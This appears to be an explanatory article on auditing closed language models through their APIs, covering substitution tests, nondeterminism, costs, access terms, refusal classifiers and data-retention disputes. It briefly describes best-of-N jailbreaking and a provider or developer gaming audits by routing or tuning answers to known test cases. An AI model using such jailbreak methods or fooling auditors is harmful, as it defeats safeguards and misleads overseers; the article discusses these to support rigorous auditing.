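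In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of 10 replies each, up to 50 tokens long. The test had a median power of 77.4% against watermarks and quantisation, meaning that it typically detected an altered model about three times in four. Quantisation stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, and the test was much weaker at detecting its mildest form. The test detected every swap between different models except those within the Llama family, which it detected about 75% of the time.

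Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in summer 2024 and flagged 11. With a 5% false-alarm rate, they would expect only one or two flags if every endpoint served the model as advertised. The test doesn't show what caused a flag or whether reasoning suffered.

Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model, so they can only compare an API's replies with its earlier ones. They cannot use the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which needs a local copy of the model to judge how typical each reply is. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that also scores each reply with the model the provider claims to serve, and tries to avoid false alarms from ordinary settings such as temperature. A different temperature shifts a whole batch of replies together, whereas a substitute model produces individual replies that remain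 unusual at any temperature.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a cheaper way to notice a change without a trusted copy. They look for prompts where two first tokens are almost tied at temperature 0, so that the reply varies between runs. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie. Suppose the tester has five such prompts, each with a 50% chance of either token, and sends each one three times. An unchanged model gives the same token all three times on one prompt with probability 1/4, and on all five prompts with probability

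$$\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^5 \approx 0.1\%$$

If every prompt now gives a constant reply, the model has almost certainly changed. The team monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected lasting changes in 8. One of these changes matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model.

This method needs a temperature near 0 and a visible first token, but GPT-6 Astra doesn't let users set the temperature or see its raw reasoning. Auditors of the newest closed models may therefore have to compare many full replies, as Gao and colleagues do. A dishonest provider could also recognise audit questions and send only those to the genuine model.

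### Why answers vary at temperature 0

Identical requests often get different replies even at temperature 0, where there are no random draws, because the model's token scores vary slightly between runs. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the service is. Batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding makes the result depend on that order.

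If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. A difference this small affects which token is chosen only when two tokens are nearly tied, but a different token can change everything after it.

A long chain of thought gives this many chances to happen. If the winning token changes at 1 position in 10,000, the chance of at least one change in 5,000 tokens is

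$$1 - 0.9999^{5000} \approx 39\%$$

Repeated runs at temperature 0 can differ, though the final answer may still be the same. Fixing the seed, which determines the random draws, would not remove this variation, because the token scores would still differ. Bugs can add to the variation. In December 2024, Anthropic found that one of its systems occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. Testers therefore need repeated runs even at temperature 0.

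### When a model is retired

OpenAI announces a shutdown date for each model it retires. After that date, the standard API stops accepting requests for the model. The first dated version of GPT-5, from August 2025, shuts down on 11 December 2026, according to a table that a user copied into the forum thread *Clarification needed*. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.5 as the replacement.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, a year after the date in the model's name, though researchers can apply for continued access. It also scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November. That model was one of those in Lau and colleagues' unsuccessful token-level audit.

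Once a model is no longer available, nobody can add a control that the original study lacked. Suppose a 2025 study found that a model failed altered riddles, and its successor solves them. The successor may reason better or have seen the riddles in training, or the original result may have been a fluke. If the researchers saved the replies, others can at least regrade them to check for marking errors. With an open-weight model, they can also rerun the experiment.

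### What a study should record

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which investigated unofficial resellers of model access and found widespread substitution, asks researchers to report the endpoint's full address, the claimed model version, the date of access and the price tier. To make a reasoning test repeatable, researchers should also save:

- Every setting, including defaults, and the tools and system prompt they supplied.
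- The complete raw replies, with the time of each request and the number of tokens it used.
- The status of each reply. An OpenAI model can use up its token limit on hidden reasoning and return no visible answer, which is different from a wrong answer.
- Results on a fixed set of control problems, which they repeat throughout the study.

The control problems should be ones that the model solves only some of the time, since a small change in the service may not affect very easy or very hard ones. Suppose a tester runs 50 control problems ten times each at the start and end of a study, and the model solves about 80%. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about

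$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 2.5 \text{ points}$$

A change of more than about 5 points would therefore suggest that the service had changed. Smaller changes could go unnoticed, so the order of the requests also matters. If a tester runs all the original problems on Monday and all the altered ones on Tuesday, an overnight change to the service will look like an effect of the alteration. Mixing the two kinds of problem in random order spreads any such change across both.

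## Who may test which models, and on what terms

Outsiders need the provider's permission to test a closed model and enough money to test it well, and both requirements limit which experiments they can run.

### What a test costs

Repeated runs, control problems and extra prompt wordings multiply the number of requests in a study. Suppose a team has 100 matched pairs and runs both versions in each pair ten times on a reasoning model that uses 20,000 tokens per reply. The team will need 2,000 replies and 40 million tokens. At a hypothetical price of $30 per million tokens, this costs $1,200. Using five wordings of the prompt raises the cost to $6,000, and repeating everything on three models at two effort levels raises it to $36,000.

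Games cost more, because the model needs a new request for every move or two. ARC Prize reports that one run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, at maximum effort with the standard harness, cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games. Ten runs, enough to estimate the variation between them, would cost about $261,000. The eight runs between medium and maximum effort, four with each harness, cost about $226,000, with only one run per setting. ARC Prize calculates costs from retail prices and accepts free API credit from AI companies, so it may have paid less. A university group without such credit would pay the full price.

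High costs can also stop testers from correcting an inconsistency. In 2026 ARC Prize changed its default system prompt to invite models more explicitly to carry notes from one move to the next. It did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Comparisons between those six models and later ones therefore reflect differences in instructions as well as ability.

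Rate limits may rule out some experiments even for evaluators who can afford them. Providers cap how many requests a user can send in a given time, and Charnock and colleagues warn that these caps may prevent evaluators from collecting enough data for a statistically significant result.

### Who gets access

Outsiders can test a model before its release only if the developer invites them. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, supported Anthropic by evaluating Claude Fable 5 before its launch in June 2026, while other groups had to wait until then.

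Some models never reach the general public. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude Mythos 5 only to approved partners. Evaluators without access can instead test the reasoning of Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model with extra safeguards. Where the safeguards do not intervene, the results are also evidence about Mythos 5. Outside evaluators have no such substitute for a model that a company uses only internally.

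Access can also end without warning. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* quotes a notice in which Anthropic said an order required it to "abruptly disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all our customers". Any study using these models had to stop, although Fable 5 later became available again.

Some providers restrict their services by country. A researcher in an unsupported country may turn to an unofficial reseller and end up testing a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* found widespread model substitution among such resellers.

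Providers' terms of use forbid some kinds of request, and a provider can suspend an account that seems to break the terms. Testing a model on altered arithmetic problems is unlikely to lead to suspension. Trying to extract memorised text or a hidden chain of thought is riskier, because it may look like an attempt to copy the model or defeat its safeguards. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", in which companies would promise not to take legal action against researchers who test models for safety in good faith, or suspend their accounts. This would remove a deterrent, but it would not give researchers log-probabilities, free credit or access to unreleased models.

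### Refusals and substitute answers

A tester who is allowed to use a model may still not get its answers. Classifiers screen every prompt to Fable 5 for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI model engineering. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how this screening complicated independent tests after the model's launch.

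When a prompt to Fable 5 was flagged, the API returned a refusal. The tester could count the refusal as a failure or have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 automatically and recorded the change in a separate log, so a tester who read only the answers would have attributed them all to Fable 5.

The scoring rule made a large difference in the affected subjects. Vals AI, another testing company, tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Neither score measures Fable 5's own reasoning in science, because the first includes another model's answers and the second marks Fable 5 wrong on questions that never reached it.

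A fairer method is to compare models only on the questions that Fable 5 answered itself. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, did this. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well ahead of Opus 4.8's 15.8% on the same tasks. But the classifiers remove mostly science questions, so the result is weak evidence of how well the models reason about science.

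Refusals can also distort the comparison between an original problem and its altered version. If a classifier flags only the altered version, accuracy on that version falls even if the model could have solved both. Gemini 1.5 Pro's refusal to "attack" blocks in Mystery Blocksworld was an early example. Testers should therefore report refusals separately for each version.

### ARC Prize and Anthropic's 30-day rule

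ARC Prize objected to a different condition on Fable 5. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and replies for 30 days for its most capable models. This applied even to organisations that had arranged zero data retention, under which the provider does not store their requests. ARC Prize requires zero data retention from every provider it tests. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 and said it would publish results if it could test without handing over the questions.

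ARC Prize's position follows from the design of its benchmark, which requires that the test-taker not know the test in advance. A stored transcript of an ARC-AGI-3 game would contain the starting grid, every move and its effect, so someone with enough transcripts could work out the rules. A developer could also benefit without training on the transcripts, by studying where its model failed and building similar games. ARC Prize already accepts that some tasks may leak through APIs, which is why it calls the set "semi-private" and plans to release a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

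Anthropic keeps the data because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. A provider that deletes each request immediately can't see this pattern. A robustness test also sends many small variations of one problem, but a classifier is unlikely to flag harmless problems such as a puzzle about a water tank.

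By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored data. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and a log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states that Anthropic has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission.

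Both arrangements depend on trust, because an outsider can't check whether a company deletes requests immediately or keeps stored requests out of training. But retention adds risks, leaving a private test vulnerable to a mistaken flag, a careless reviewer or a security breach for at least a month. If those risks are small, 30 days of storage probably does little damage to the test. But ARC Prize can't measure them, and its leaderboard is useful only if readers believe that the questions stayed private.

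Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement within three months. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to banks, law firms and other regulated businesses that could not use the models with confidential material. Under the planned system, the customer stores the data in its own cloud account, Anthropic's software scans it for signs of misuse, and any warnings go to the customer. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can have zero data retention.

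This design could suit a benchmark organisation, since the test would stay on its own storage. However, Anthropic developed it with more than 100 business customers, and the announcement does not mention evaluators. The 30-day rule also remains the default. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists Claude Fable 5.2 among the models subject to it unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception.

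ARC Prize eventually tested Fable 5. ARC Prize's *Results* page now lists scores for Fable 5 on the first two versions of ARC-AGI and for Fable 5.2 on all three. Since ARC Prize insists on zero data retention, Anthropic presumably authorised an exception to its retention requirement. Fable 5 still has no score on ARC-AGI-3, but neither does Claude Opus 5.5, which is not on the list of models for which Anthropic requires retention. The missing score may therefore have another cause, such as cost.

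### The case for deeper access

Even on better terms, testers would have only prompts and replies. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is too little for a rigorous audit. They are mainly concerned with harm, and many of their examples are attacks that make a model misbehave, but three of their arguments also apply to tests of reasoning.

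A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so testers have to guess which ones matter. A model might solve the pump puzzle with the pump off every third day and fail after some other change that nobody thought of. Casper and colleagues also point out that black-box testers cannot study the parts of a system separately. In the tests of Fable 5, for example, the testers received the combined output of a classifier and one or two models. Finally, a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to the test cases without fixing the underlying weakness.

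Token probabilities would settle some questions cheaply. Suppose a model answers the altered pump puzzle correctly with day 8, but a tester wants to know whether the old answer, day 4, still has some pull. If the model gives day 4 a probability of 1%, estimating that by sampling, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, takes

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{0.002^2} \approx 2{,}500 \text{ replies}$$

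When an API returns log-probabilities, an evaluator can measure the probability of an answer with one request if the model answers immediately. A reasoning model requires more requests, because the probability of its answer depends on the chain of thought the model writes first, which varies between runs.

A tester with access to the weights could look for evidence of the calculation itself. If the model works through the pump puzzle day by day, something in its internal activity should track the water level. The tester could change that activity to represent 11 litres on day 3 instead of 6, and see whether the answer moves to day 4, as the changed level implies. If it does, the model is using the level to reach its answer. Finding nothing would be less conclusive, because the model might represent the level in a form the tester did not look for.

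With a searchable copy of the training data, a tester could see whether it included a benchmark, instead of having to infer this from contamination tests. The tester could also count the copies, which affect how much a model gains from them by their number. Reworded copies would be harder to find, and the tester would have to decide how similar a text must be to count as a copy. To find out whether the model recalled an answer, the tester would still need either altered problems or access to both the weights and the data, which Ruis and colleagues had.

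### Security and the value of black-box tests

Developers have strong reasons to refuse access. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and a rival could learn a lot from the training data. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that giving outsiders no access before release minimises the security risk. But evaluators can then test the model only with its public safeguards in place, which can hide how capable it is.

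Some people also doubt that deeper access is necessary. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as checking inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case for black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that auditors can choose new inputs, use the same test on models with different designs, and repeat it easily, with fewer of the risks of deeper access. Its claim that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice is too strong for a commercial service, which may route requests to another model or change between the test and later use. Still, the tester studies the system that people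 use, including the filters and instructions that an experiment on bare weights leaves out.

Black-box studies have also found a great deal without needing the weights of a closed model. For example, they found that some models answered altered riddles with remembered answers to the originals, and that some commercial endpoints produced different output from the advertised model.

### Access without handing over the model

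Casper and colleagues describe a compromise they call "de facto white-box" access. The tester can run any procedure on the model, including ones that read or change its internal activity, but can't copy the weights. A developer could provide this through a special API or in a secure room for visiting researchers, with contracts that penalise leaks. In the water-level experiment, the tester would send code to the developer's computers and receive only the measurements and the model's answers.

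*Frontier AI Auditing*, from January 2026, describes outside access as often limited to a black-box API and dependent on the developer's discretion, with very little access to model internals, training data or companies' own test results.

Academic programmes can reduce costs without changing the level of access. Anthropic has announced an offer for 10,000 scientists. Verified heads of research groups get a Team subscription and can add their groups free or at a reduced price for up to a year. A subscription is useful for everyday research, but most of the experiments on reasoning need the API, where the tester controls the system prompt and tools.

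A provider could answer questions about contamination without releasing any training data. The tester would send a list of benchmark questions, and the provider would search its data and report how many exact and near matches it found for each. To check the search, the tester could mix in passages that are almost certainly in the data, such as famous speeches, and new passages written that week. A search that missed the speeches or found the new passages would be unreliable. This would work well for public benchmarks, but with a private one the tester would have to give the provider the questions it wanted to protect, which is the problem ARC Prize faced with Fable 5.
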